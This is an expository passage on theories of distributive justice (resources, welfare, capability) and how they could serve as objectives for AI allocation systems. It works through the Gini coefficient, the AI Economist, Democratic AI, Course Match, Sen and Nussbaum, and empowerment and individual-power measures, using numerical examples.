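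Roemer does not conclude that egalitarians must equalise welfare. He thinks principles of justice have to take account of which goods people are dividing, and Scanlon agrees. The theorem does succeed against anyone who counts everything that affects utility as a resource. To avoid its conclusion, a resource egalitarian needs an independent reason to count Ben's impairment, but not Cleo's taste, as a shortage of resources. Scanlon's shared interests could supply one, since everybody has an interest in being able to get about and few have an interest in expensive food.

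Some rules fall between equalising resources and equalising welfare. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer start from impartiality, solidarity (roughly, that people gain or lose together when the total changes) and a requirement that disabled people receive at least as much wealth as able ones. The rules that satisfy all three equalise some index of wealth and welfare, with equal wealth at one extreme and equal welfare at the other. In a later version, *Impartiality, priority, and solidarity in the theory of justice* (2005), they offer this result as a justification for indices such as Rawls's. This is a problem for a planner who chose resources to avoid measuring welfare, because every rule in the family except equal wealth requires levels of welfare that are comparable between people.

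## Resource equality as an objective for a learning system

A system that equalises money or hours of help may be able to use existing records, which measure these resources in units that are the same for everyone and start from a natural zero. In *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021) turn strict egalitarianism into the rule that a public agency should give a resource to the person whose receiving it would minimise overall inequality, given what people already have. They note that the rule needs a cardinal scale that is comparable between people, which money and hours provide. They set aside differences in what people can do with the same resources.

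The rule applies to everything people hold, including what they get from other sources. Suppose a system has 1,260 hours of help a month to divide among four people, and one of them, Ana, already gets 300 hours a month from her family. To equalise total help, the system should give Ana 90 hours and the others 390 each. But if the family's help is unrecorded and the system counts only the hours it gives, it will give each person 315 and record perfect equality, although Ana will have 615.

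A system can at least count family help in hours. To add up different goods, however, it needs prices, and quiet streets and flexible employers don't have them. Asking people what they would pay brings back the problem with Dev's dollars, which are worth more to him because he has few. Shared goods such as parks are also hard to add up, because everyone can use the whole park and it doesn't divide into individual shares. If a system splits the park's cost equally among residents, it credits someone across town with as much as someone who lives next to it.

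Health and talent are harder still, because nobody can sell them and a system can observe only their effects. Low earnings may reflect a lack of talent or a preference for short hours. Of these, Dworkin would compensate people only for the lack of talent, but an income record does not distinguish the two.

### The Gini coefficient

The usual measure of inequality in income or wealth is the Gini coefficient:

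G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is what person i holds and n is the number of people. The coefficient is 0 when everyone holds the same amount and (n − 1)/n when one person holds everything. If four people have 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins, three pairs differ by 8 coins. The double sum counts each pair twice, so the numerator is 48. The denominator is 2 × 4 × 16 = 128, so G = 0.375.

Doubling everyone's coins leaves G unchanged, but giving everyone 10 more lowers it to 0.11, so the measure is reliable only if the zero point is well chosen. It also ignores some differences that matter to egalitarians. If the four people had 7, 7, 1 and 1 coins, G would still be 0.375, although the poorest would have half as much as before. A system that only minimised G could also leave everyone with a single coin, so designers usually combine G with a measure of total output.

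### Taxes set by a learned planner

The best-known attempt to do this is *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), which trained a system to maximise equality times productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is 1 − G × n/(n − 1), where G is the Gini coefficient and n is the number of people. It runs from 0, when one person has everything, to 1, when everyone has the same amount. For the people with 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins, the score is 0.5 × 16 = 8.

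This objective is more egalitarian than it looks. Multiplying it out gives the total minus the sum of the gaps between pairs, divided by n − 1. For four people, that equals

2 × (poorest) + 4/3 × (second poorest) + 2/3 × (second richest) + 0 × (richest)

An extra coin for the richest person therefore adds nothing to the score. With two people, the objective ranks distributions exactly as maximin does. It also avoids the worst fault of a pure gap rule, under which destroying the richest person's coins can raise the score.

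In the simulated economy, four or ten agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. A house earns its builder 10 to 30 coins, depending on skill. At the start of each of ten tax years, the planner sets a rate for each of seven income brackets, and the agents share the revenue equally. The agents and the planner both learn by trial and error. The agents maximise a utility that rises with coins and falls with labour. Since each side's best policy depends on the other's, training can be unstable. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the agents without taxes first, then exposed them to highly random taxes before letting the planner optimise tax rates.

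The learned taxes scored over 12% higher than taxes set by a formula of the economist Emmanuel Saez with four agents, and 8.6% higher with ten. *The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier version of the work, reported 47% more equality than an untaxed market, with 11% lower productivity. The learned schedule set its highest rates on middle incomes. High earners learned to cut their tax bills by shifting income between years, but the learned taxes still outscored the alternatives.

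Saez's formula is a fairly weak baseline here because it maximises a weighted sum of utilities, not this product. A simplified US federal tax schedule often beat it on the product, especially with ten agents, and in one scenario the learned taxes had no statistically significant lead over that schedule. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the result "suggestive rather than decisive" because the ranking depends on the welfare function and on agents having no responses beyond those simulated. Zheng and colleagues themselves say that the results are not ready for real policy.

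The objective also differs from Dworkin's because it counts coins but not labour. If two equally skilled agents work different hours, the planner treats the extra coins of the one who works longer as inequality. Dworkin's envy test would not count them as inequality, because the other agent could have worked the same hours. The planner cannot observe skill, so it cannot tell whether a rich agent is talented or hard-working.

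Later work has mostly changed the population or the planner. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) keeps the same product and again hides skills from the planner. It reports much more equality than a standard reinforcement learning planner achieves, at similar productivity. *TaxAgent* (2025) uses a language model as the planner and reports that it produces a better social outcome in simulation than Saez's formula does. *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026) simulates economies with several groups of households for up to 300 years and measures income and wealth inequality within each group.

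*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses language models for both the planner and 100 workers, whose skills match US census data. The planner maximises the sum of the workers' utilities, each divided by income, so its objective is not equality of resources. In the experiments it finished 10 to 35% below Saez's taxes, although the abstract claims an improvement on them. These systems are useful for finding out how simulated people respond to a tax, but they are weaker evidence that a learned tax is the best available. Rawat points out that for most methods of this kind, convergence means only that training has stopped changing the policy.

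### A redistribution rule trained on votes

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a system to win votes rather than choosing a formula for equality themselves. In their game, one player receives 10 coins a round and the other three receive equal amounts of 10 or fewer. Each player decides how much to put into a common fund, which grows by 60% and is then divided according to a rule. Koster and colleagues compared the learned rule with three others. The strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally, and the libertarian rule pays players in proportion to their contributions. The liberal egalitarian rule, for which they cite Dworkin, pays players in proportion to the *fraction* of their coins that they contributed.

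Suppose the rich player contributes 5 of their 10 coins and each poor player contributes both of their coins. The fund grows from 11 to 17.6 coins, and the rich player keeps the other 5.

| Rule | Payout to rich player | Payout to each poor player | Rich player's final coins | Each poor player's final coins | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 | 9.4 | 4.4 | 0.17 |
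| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 | 13.0 | 3.2 | 0.33 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 0.08 |

Dividing the fund equally leaves players less equal than the liberal egalitarian rule does, because the rich player starts with more. But the table holds contributions fixed. In the experiments, rich players contributed less under the liberal egalitarian rule when the others were poorer, which left less to share.

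Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted, then trained a redistribution rule to win these simulated votes. New groups of people played under the learned rule and an alternative, and voted for the one they wanted to play again. The learned rule won 66.2% of votes against strict egalitarianism, 60.8% against libertarianism and 54.5% against liberal egalitarianism. Under the most unequal conditions, it won only 47.4% against liberal egalitarianism, which was not reliably different from a tie. The learned rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one but paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins.

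When Koster and colleagues replaced the players modelled on human behaviour with rational ones, the system learned to favour poor players so heavily that rich human players stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. The original rule won 57.2% of votes against this version.

These votes are evidence of what people will accept in a small game, but they are not evidence that the winning rule is fair. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained on votes could favour a majority over a minority. Karten and colleagues later saw this happen in a simulation of three workers who elected their planner. Two of the workers kept electing each other, and the third's utility stayed about 25% lower.

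*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to a shared pool that runs down if people keep what they receive. The learned rule adjusted how much it gave out according to the size of the pool, and temporarily gave less to people who did not contribute. A simpler version that people could understand worked about as well and was more popular. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends the problem to networks and compares equal and contribution-based sharing with a learned planner. Rawat cites *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) for the point that imitated players are a poor guide to people who expect the system to model them and act strategically.

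### Computing Dworkin's auction

A system can also run Dworkin's auction directly by computing its competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, which consists of the prices at which everything sells when all budgets are the same and the bundles people buy at those prices. For divisible goods, a computer can often find this outcome by maximising the product of people's scores for their bundles. For Mia and Tom, the product is 32 × 32 = 1,024 under the auction's result, the highest of any division, and 27 × 27 = 729 under the even split. This method works here because doubling a bundle multiplies either person's score for it by the same factor.

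Multiplying all of Mia's scores by ten would not change the answer, so the computation, like the envy test, does not require comparing her welfare with Tom's. It therefore suits the preference comparisons that language model developers collect, provided that the system records who made each one.

Universities face a version of this problem when they allocate places on courses. Places are indivisible, so with exactly equal budgets there may be no price that matches demand to supply. If two students have 100 points each and both will spend everything on the last place, both can afford it at any price up to 100 and neither can above that. In 2011 the economist Eric Budish proposed an approximate version, in which budgets differ slightly at random and the number of places filled may differ slightly from the number available. If one student has 101 points, only that student can afford the place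 at a price of 101. The other student may still envy the first student's schedule, but Budish proved that removing a single course from it would end the envy. The Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania adopted Course Match, a system based on this method, in 2013.

Learning the students' preferences is harder. A student who takes 5 courses out of 30 has 142,506 possible schedules, far too many to rank. In Course Match, students instead score each course and can adjust the scores of pairs that go together well or badly. This requires at most 30 scores and 435 adjustments, but it cannot express a preference that depends on three courses at once. Students also make mistakes, and because the algorithm relies on their scores, it will then give them a schedule they don't want.

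If hours of help are the only good, equal budgets give Ben 315 hours regardless of his impairment. To take the impairment into account, the system would also have to estimate how much insurance against it people would buy in Dworkin's hypothetical insurance market.

### Estimating hypothetical insurance

Population statistics can show how common an impairment is, and market prices can show what many remedies cost. But no data show what insurance people would buy if they had equal wealth and did not know their own health or talents. People who buy real insurance have unequal wealth and often know something about their own risks.

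Researchers could estimate one missing quantity, people's caution, from choices between gambles. Three of the ways of valuing functioning in the earlier insurance example, √f, log f and −1/f, belong to a family in which a number γ measures caution. Its values there are 1/2, 1 and 2. For Ben, who needs two hours to do what Ana does with one, the policy that buyers would choose satisfies

Ben's hours / each other person's hours = 2^(1 − 1/γ)

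A survey might ask people without impairments how many guaranteed hours they would accept in place of an even chance of 200 or 400. Someone with γ = 1 would accept 283, and someone with γ = 3 would accept 253. Under the formula, Ben would get 315 hours if γ were 1 and 436 if it were 3. His share therefore depends heavily on answers to a hypothetical question, since a difference of 30 hours in those answers changes it by 121.

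In Koster and colleagues' game, players vote knowing how many coins they receive, so rich players can choose the rule that benefits the rich. If the experimenters assigned the coins only after the vote, players would have to choose a rule without knowing whether they would be rich or poor, which is close to the choice Dworkin describes. This would improve on a survey because real money would be at stake, but the original players earned at most £8, and people who gamble with £8 may be far more careful with their health or their working lives.

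A simulator like the AI Economist could help with insurance against low earnings. If a buyer is equally likely to turn out to be any of the agents, the best insurance policy for that buyer is the tax schedule with the highest average utility, which a planner could learn. That schedule would depend on the utility function the designers gave the agents. Zheng and colleagues set the parameter corresponding to γ at 0.23, which would give Ben about 40 hours if used in the formula above.

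Neither method can make people forget their talents. A pianist may fear losing a hand more than losing an eye, and asking her to imagine that she does not know she can play will not remove that preference. Averaging over many people reduces the influence of any one person's talents, but not of talents that most people share. For instance, most of the people choosing insurance against blindness would be sighted.

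The 2 in the formula is also an estimate. If Ben needed three hours to match one of Ana's, the formula would use a 3, and with γ = 2 his share would rise from 404 hours to 461. To find the right number, a system would have to observe what Ben can do with an hour of help, not just record how many hours he receives.

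## Capability: what people are really able to do and be

Ben needs two hours of help to do what Ana does with one, and neither equal welfare nor equal hours makes up for that. Sen proposed making people equal in what they are able to do. He reached this view by elimination, using a case in which the same person does badly under every rival view.

Suppose a contented disabled man needs costly equipment to get about. Maximising total utility would not provide it, because money adds less to his happiness than to other people's, and equalising utility would not provide it, because he is already as happy as anyone. He has the same income and liberties as everyone else, so Rawls's primary goods give him no claim to it either. Combining the three principles doesn't help, because none of them supports giving him the equipment. Sen concludes that if we still think he should have it, we must have some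 other reason, and suggests that the reason is his inability to move about. Sen calls being able to move about a basic capability. His other examples are being able to meet one's nutritional needs, to be clothed and sheltered, and to take part in community life.

Someone who thinks the man's contentment settles the matter can reject the last step. Sen says his case against the rival views would hold even if capability were the wrong replacement, and he offers equal capability as only a partial guide to what equality requires.

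Sen presents the capability view as an extension of Rawls's. Rawls defended primary goods by what people can do with them, but then counted the goods themselves. For example, he counted the social bases of self-respect rather than self-respect. Needs vary with health, climate, working conditions and body size, so equal goods can leave people with very unequal abilities.

### From goods to capability sets

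Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, uses a bicycle to separate the steps between owning something and benefiting from it. A bicycle has the characteristic of being a means of transport, whoever owns it. Two people with identical bicycles may still differ greatly in how well they can move about, if one of them is disabled. His book *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) writes this as

b = fᵢ(c(x))

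Here x is the list of goods a person holds, and c turns goods into characteristics in the same way for everyone. The function fᵢ describes how person i uses those characteristics, and b is the resulting list of functionings. People can usually use the same goods in several ways and choose between several bundles of goods. If Fᵢ contains all the ways of using goods open to person i, and Xᵢ all the bundles they could obtain, their capability set is

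Qᵢ = {f(c(x)) : f ∈ Fᵢ, x ∈ Xᵢ}

In words, it contains every combination of functionings that the person could reach.

A person's body is only one influence on f. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* also lists climate and pollution, public services, social customs, and how families divide food and care among their members. Customs explain why relative poverty can matter so much. Adam Smith observed that the clothes a person needs to appear in public without shame depend on the society, so someone with a low income in a rich country may lack this capability altogether, although the same income would secure it in a poor one.

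Because f depends on surroundings, a planner can sometimes raise a low conversion rate instead of compensating for it. If adapting Ben's home let him do as much with an hour as Ana does, the planner could achieve equal functioning by giving each of the four people 315 hours.

Sen separates capability from functioning by comparing a person who fasts with one who starves. Both may be equally undernourished, but the one who fasts could have eaten. Sen thinks that taking away every option except the one a person would choose anyway can be a real loss to them, although standard consumer theory treats it as harmless. He suggests two ways to represent this loss. We can treat choosing as a valuable functioning in its own right, or describe each outcome together with its alternatives, writing x/S for choosing x from the set S. If the options shrink from S to T, a person who still picks x now has x/T,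 which may be worth less than x/S.

The second notation conflicts with a common assumption about rational choice, that someone who picks an option from a set would still pick it if other options were removed. Sen says he might choose *The Times* over other newspapers, but read no newspaper if the government banned all the others. A reward model that gives each option a fixed score, like the ones developers fit to comparisons, could not represent these choices.

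### Equal functioning for the four people

The 1,260 hours divide as they did under equal welfare, but with each person's functioning rate in place of their welfare rate. If f is the common level of functioning, then

f (1 + 2 + 1 + 1) = 5f = 1,260, so f = 252

| Person | Hours | Functioning | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 252 | 252 | 252 |
| Ben | 504 | 252 | 504 |
| Cleo | 252 | 252 | 126 |
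| Dev | 252 | 252 | 504 |

Ben gets twice as many hours as anyone else, whatever his mood. Cleo's expensive taste brings her no extra hours, and Dev's adaptation to deprivation no longer reduces his share. A welfarist will point out that Cleo ends up with a quarter of Ben's welfare. The division also depends heavily on how hard it is to help Ben. If he needed ten hours to match one of Ana's, he would get 969 and the others only 97 each. Capability theorists who ask for enough rather than equality can avoid this, provided they set the level of "enough" low.

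The calculation equalises the most functioning each person could reach, not the amount they achieve. Suppose Ana likes a quiet life and uses only half of any help she gets. If a system equalised achieved functioning, it would give her and Ben 420 hours each and Cleo and Dev 210 each. Everyone would then achieve 210 units, and Ana would leave 210 hours unused. Under equal capability, she gets 252 hours and may leave half of them unused.

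### Reading a set by one number

So far the example has treated functioning as a single quantity, which leaves out most of what a capability set contains. Suppose that help enables two functionings, mobility and participation in community life. An hour of help gives Ana, Cleo or Dev one unit of either. Ben's impairment affects only his mobility, so he needs three hours for a unit of mobility and one for a unit of participation. If he wants the same amount of both, he needs an average of two hours per unit, as before.

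With 252 hours, Ana can reach any combination of mobility and participation that adds up to no more than 252 units. With 504 hours, Ben can match her at 126 units of each. But he can reach at most 168 units of mobility, compared with her 252, and up to 504 units of participation, twice her limit. Neither set of combinations contains the other, so whether the sets count as equal depends on how the planner reduces a set to a number.

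| What the planner equalises | Hours for Ana, Cleo and Dev | Hours for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| The most that each could have of both in equal amounts | 252 each | 504 |
| The most mobility each could have | 210 each | 630 |
| The most participation each could have | 315 each | 315 |
| The number of combinations, in whole units | 266 each | 462 |

Any rule based only on the best combination also leaves out choice. If a system gave Ben 126 units of each functioning on a fixed timetable, he would score the same under the first rule as he does with 504 hours to use as he likes.

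Counting combinations at least gives weight to choice. In 1990, the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu made a formal argument for it, based on three axioms for ranking sets of options by freedom of choice.

- Any two sets with only one option each offer the same freedom.
- A set of two different options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they rank, and neither does removing an option from both.

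Under these axioms, the planner must rank sets of options by how many options they contain. By the first axiom, having only a bus ranks equally with having only a car. If a train is added to both, a bus and a train rank equally with a car and a train. The first axiom also ranks having only a train equally with having only a bicycle. If a car is added to both, a car and a train rank equally with a car and a bicycle. So a bus and a train offer the same amount of freedom as a car and a bicycle. Similar swaps make any two sets of the same size tie, and the second and third axioms rank larger sets above smaller ones.

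The proof is sound, but the axioms leave out too much. The first ignores quality, so three dreadful options give as much freedom as three excellent ones, which Sen found absurd. The third ignores diversity, although a red car adds much less to the freedom of someone who already has a blue one than to that of someone who has only a train. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the option of buying a tenth brand of washing powder with the option of voting. It also cites Sen's view that eradicating malaria increases people's capability without increasing the number of options they have. In the table, counting gives Ben 42 fewer hours than the first rule does, because it includes thousands of combinations in which he has plenty of company but can hardly leave the house.

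### Sen's open list and Nussbaum's ten capabilities

A planner therefore has to judge which functionings matter and how much. Sen refuses to give a fixed list because he thinks the people concerned should decide through public reasoning and democratic procedures, and a philosopher's list would pre-empt their decision. He doesn't expect full agreement, but he thinks partial agreement is often enough. Suppose four people value a unit of literacy at 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 of a unit of health. They would all prefer one unit of literacy and two of health to two of literacy and one of health, but they would disagree about whether three units of literacy are worth more than one of health.

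The same method would narrow the range for Ben's share. If everyone agreed that mobility should make up between 40% and 60% of the mix, he would need between 1.8 and 2.2 hours for each unit of functioning. His share would then be between about 473 and 533 hours. A system could treat any division in that range as acceptable, but it would need a further rule to choose one.

Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher who worked with Sen in the late 1980s, does provide a list of ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; living with concern for other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment. She derives them from human dignity and asks governments to guarantee everyone a minimum level of each. A surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of another, so a rich athlete who can't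 read still has a claim to be taught.

Her minimum is a different distribution rule from equality. If it were 200 units of functioning, bringing all four people up to it would take 1,000 hours, and the rule would not determine how to divide the remaining 260. If it were 300 units, it would take 1,500 hours, more than the 1,260 available, and the rule alone would not determine whom to leave short.

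Critics doubt that Nussbaum's list is universal. Susan Okin found it suspicious that years of discussion across cultures had left Nussbaum with much the same Aristotelian list she started from. Nussbaum answers that she offers the list for democratic debate and that each society can specify the items for itself. This brings her closer to Sen in practice, since neither thinks a philosopher should set the final weights. Her list still gives the debate a starting point and makes it harder for a designer to leave out play or affection just because they are difficult to measure.

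Baujard and Gilardone (2015) argue in *Sen is not a capability theorist* that people misread Sen when they take him to be merely replacing utility with capability. On this usual reading, a planner scores each person's capability and then combines the scores. Baujard and Gilardone regard this as welfarism in form, with capability in place of utility. The objective W(m₁, …, mₙ) has this form. Sen's lecture gives the usual reading some support, since it suggests that planners could equalise or add up an index of capabilities. But if the public must choose the weights, a designer cannot take them from Sen's theory or infer them from data about what people consume.

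### Midfare and the charge of athleticism

Cohen accepted Sen's case against welfare and primary goods but thought "capability" was the wrong name for what they leave out. His chapter in *The Quality of Life* distinguishes what goods enable people to do from what goods do for people. Food nourishes a baby, but the baby doesn't exercise any ability in being nourished. Likewise, insecticide protects people from malaria while they sleep. Cohen coined the word "midfare" for the states that goods produce in people, which in turn affect their utility. Being nourished, for example, comes between having food and enjoying it. He also complained that Sen's language suggests an "athletic" ideal, in which life goes well only if people achieve its good features through their own activity.

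Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, agrees that this criticism would be damaging if accurate. He replies that freedom, for Sen, requires people's preferences to determine what happens, even if somebody else acts. Doctors who follow an unconscious patient's known wishes therefore respect that patient's freedom. Getting what one wants by luck is not enough, because a prisoner could then become free by learning to like prison. The person must get A if they prefer A, and B if they prefer B.

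This answers the charge of athleticism, but not all of Cohen's objection. A villager who preferred to keep the mosquitoes would still benefit from spraying they could not stop, and a baby benefits from nutrition without having settled preferences about it. It seems better to admit that some of people's claims are to being in a good state rather than to having freedom, and to measure functioning directly for people who cannot choose.

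Pettit adds a requirement that Sen does not state, that whether people get what they prefer should not depend on someone else's favour. Suppose the company that runs the system could withdraw Ben's 504 hours of help whenever it liked. On Pettit's view, Ben would not really have the capability that those hours seem to give him, however reliably the help arrived. For Ben to have the capability, the designer would have to make the help a secure entitlement.

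### Whether capability is a separate currency

In *Sovereign Virtue* (2000), Dworkin argued that Sen's view turns into either equality of welfare or equality of resources. Sen counts happiness and self-respect among the functionings. If a planner should make people equally able to be happy, people who are hard to please have a claim to more, as they do under equality of welfare. If the planner should only give people equal personal and external resources for pursuing happiness, the view is the same as equality of resources.

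The example of the four people shows that the first half of the dilemma is a matter of degree. Cleo gets 252 hours when only functioning counts, 388 when enjoyment makes up half of the score, as in the earlier objective list, and 560 when it makes up all of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy confirms that capability theorists count happiness as a functioning, so they need to limit its weight if they want to avoid compensating Cleo for her taste. The second half of the dilemma is weaker. Dworkin's hypothetical insurance gave Ben 405 hours under the first policy we considered. It gave him 504, the same as equal capability, only when buyers cared only about the worst outcome.

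Thomas Pogge, a philosopher who studied with Rawls, defends equality of resources in *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?* (2002). He argues that equalising resources can do much more for disabled people than Sen thinks. If a city pays for buses that only some residents can board, the others receive less than their share of a public good, and they can demand accessible buses without appealing to capabilities. Pogge objects to also compensating people for natural differences as such, because officials would then have to rank people's natural endowments and declare some inferior overall.

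Pogge's first argument explains many claims that disabled people make, but it doesn't cover the extra hour that Ben would need even in a perfectly designed city. His second identifies a real risk of humiliation, but the risk isn't unique to the capability approach, since Dworkin's insurance also requires somebody to certify that Ben has an impairment. Finding that Ben needs two hours to get ready in the morning is also not a judgement on his worth. Pogge also asks how to weigh capabilities against each other, who should pay, and what to do about conditions such as blindness that no payment can remove. Sen usually answers such questions by saying that he offers a way of evaluating freedom, not a complete theory of justice. The designer of an AI system can't give that answer, because the system has to allocate the hours somehow.

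In *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, Lundgard (2020) thinks developers often choose resources as their measure without noticing, because they describe unfairness as a problem of resource allocation. He argues that the resulting systems are open to the capability theorists' complaint that resource measures are biased against disabled people, and proposes that communities help choose the measure through a democratic process. One of his tests for a measure is whether the public can understand and verify it. Resources do better on this test, since anyone can check how many hours Ben received but few could check his conversion rate.

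### What the statistics record

Sen and the economist Mahbub ul Haq developed the Human Development Index in 1990 for the United Nations Development Programme. It gives equal weight to longevity, schooling and national income per head. Sen disliked its crudeness, but ul Haq persuaded him that only a single number could compete with GDP for attention. The index draws attention to facts that income figures leave out. In the programme's 2010 report, South Africa had more than twice the income per head of the Philippines, but life expectancy was 52 years in South Africa and 72 in the Philippines.

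Income is a resource, and longevity and schooling are achieved functionings, so strictly the index does not measure capability. Sen argues, reasonably, that life expectancy is still evidence of capability because nearly everyone who has the option of living longer takes it. This argument works for any functioning that almost everyone wants, but not for one like attending political meetings, which many people are free to do and don't.

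Equalising even a good indicator can be unfair. Women generally live longer than men, largely for biological reasons, so a planner who equalised life expectancy would favour men in health care. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Sen rejects favouring men in this way because the fairness of the process matters as well as the result. The index is also limited for a system that serves individuals, because it describes whole countries and so provides no mᵢ for any one person.

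The global Multidimensional Poverty Index, which the United Nations Development Programme and researchers at Oxford introduced in 2010, assesses households on ten indicators of health, education and living standards, including nutrition, school attendance, clean water and electricity. It classes people as poor if their household is deprived in at least a third of the weighted indicators. The index is the proportion of people who are poor multiplied by the average share of the weighted indicators in which they are deprived. If 4 people in 10 are poor and they are deprived in half of the weighted indicators on average, the index is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The indicators measure functionings and goods, not the options people have. They also give everyone in a household the same score, even if the boys eat better than the girls.

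The ICECAP questionnaires, designed by health economists in Britain, come closest to measuring capability. The adult version asks how far people are able to feel settled and secure, have love and support, be independent, achieve and progress, and have enjoyment. Each of the five questions has four possible answers, which gives 1,024 profiles. Scores run from 0, for someone with none of these capabilities, to 1, for someone with all of them in full, and the weights come from a survey of the public.

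Asking people what they *can* do distinguishes someone who fasts from someone who starves, which a record of food intake can't do. But the answers are self-reports, which can mislead. Having learned to want little, Dev may say that he can have all the enjoyment he wants, and people may misjudge options they have never tried. Relying on usage records instead would show that Ana used 126 of her 252 hours, but not what she could have done with the rest.

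## Measuring capability as human power over outcomes

To estimate what Ana could have done with the hours she left unused, a system needs a model of how the world would have responded if she had chosen differently. AI researchers have proposed two measures that rely on such a model. Empowerment is how much a person's actions can influence future states of the world, and individual power, a newer measure, estimates how many possible goals a person could attain.

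### Empowerment

Three computer scientists, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, introduced empowerment in 2005. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to future states. Engineers use "capacity" for the most information that a noisy line can carry. In this case, actions go in and states of the world come out:

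empowerment = max over p(a) of Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂( p(s|a) / p(s) )

The sum covers every action a and every later state s. Here p(s|a) is the chance of reaching s after a, and p(s) is the overall chance of reaching s if the person picks actions with probabilities p(a). The logarithm is large when an action makes a state much more likely than it is overall. The maximum is over all choices of p(a), so it measures the most influence the person could have, not how they will behave.

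When the outcome of every action is certain, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different outcomes the person can bring about. Someone facing four doors to four rooms has 2 bits of empowerment, and locking one door reduces this to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Empowerment also falls when actions are unreliable. Two buttons with different effects give 1 bit if they always work, but only 0.53 bits if each has the other's effect one time in ten.

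The formula doesn't refer to a goal, so a system can unlock doors for Ana without knowing which room she wants, and Dev's low expectations don't affect his score. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite assistants built on this idea. Work from 2020 rewarded an assistant for the diversity of the final states a person could reach, and work from 2024 scaled up the approach by learning to predict how a person's actions affect future states.

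A measure that leaves out goals can also favour a system that gives a person many options but not the one he wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this with an example, adapted here for Ben, who has three turns. One system gives him a panel of seven lights and lets him switch one light or none at each turn, but prevents him from going anywhere. Another system keeps the lights fixed but will take him to any one of four places. The panel allows 8 choices a turn, so 8³ = 512 sequences, or 9 bits. The transport allows only 13 sequences, or about 3.7 bits, because he can go to one of four places on any of the three turns or stay where he is. If Ben wants to be in one of the four places, maximising his empowerment gives him the lights and leaves him unable to get there.

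Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that the language model Claude carried out their mathematical derivations, but anyone can check this example by counting. They also simulated 50,000 states in which every outcome was a possible goal, so no influence was wasted, unlike in the lights example. Even then, empowerment and individual power ranked only about four-fifths of pairs of states the same way.

### Individual power

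Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, include goals without asking the system to guess which ones people have. They define a goal as any set of states that a person might want the world to be in. The system needs a list of possible goals and a model of how each person would behave if they pursued each one, including the mistakes they would make. For one person and one goal, it then calculates C, the discounted chance of attaining the goal:

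- C = 1 if the goal already holds.
- C = 0 if the process has ended and the goal does not hold.
- Otherwise, C = γ × (the expected value of C in the next state).

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so goals that take longer to reach count for less. Suppose that if Ben tried to get to the library, he would have an 80% chance of arriving in two steps and would otherwise never arrive. If γ is 0.9, C is 0.8 × 0.9² ≈ 0.65, whether or not he wants to go.

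Six axioms largely determine this formula. Among other things, they require C to depend only on the probabilities of what happens, to be zero exactly when the person cannot attain the goal, and to depend at each step only on the possible values of C at the next step. The axioms also allow formulas that transform the values before or after averaging them. Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest formula, which they describe as a pragmatic decision.

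The next step combines the chances for all of a person's possible goals into their individual power, in bits:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

Here the axioms do determine the form of the equation.

- Under neutrality, power depends only on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are. It must also rise with every C, and comparisons between two situations must ignore any goal that is equally attainable in both. Adding an unattainable goal must change nothing. Together, these conditions mean that power depends on a sum with one term for each goal.
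- Reliability preference says that power rises if chance shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. The terms must therefore grow faster than C does.
- Delay invariance says that discounting every C by the same factor never reverses a comparison. This makes each term a power of C, with ζ greater than 1.
- Composition additivity says that power over two unconnected parts of life adds up. Someone who can choose among four rooms and two meals has eight combinations, or 3 bits, which is 2 for the rooms plus 1 for the meals. This is why the formula has a logarithm.

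The table shows the effect of ζ in simple cases, ignoring delay. The axioms rule out ζ = 1, but it is useful for comparison.

| Situation | Power if ζ = 1 | Power if ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A choice among four certain outcomes | 2 | 2 |
| A choice between two certain outcomes | 1 | 1 |
| A choice between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes | 1 | 0 |
| No choice, and one certain outcome | 0 | 0 |
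| No choice, and four equally likely outcomes | 0 | −2 |

Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2, partly because it makes the scale symmetrical. For example, full control over four outcomes scores 2, and leaving them entirely to chance scores −2.

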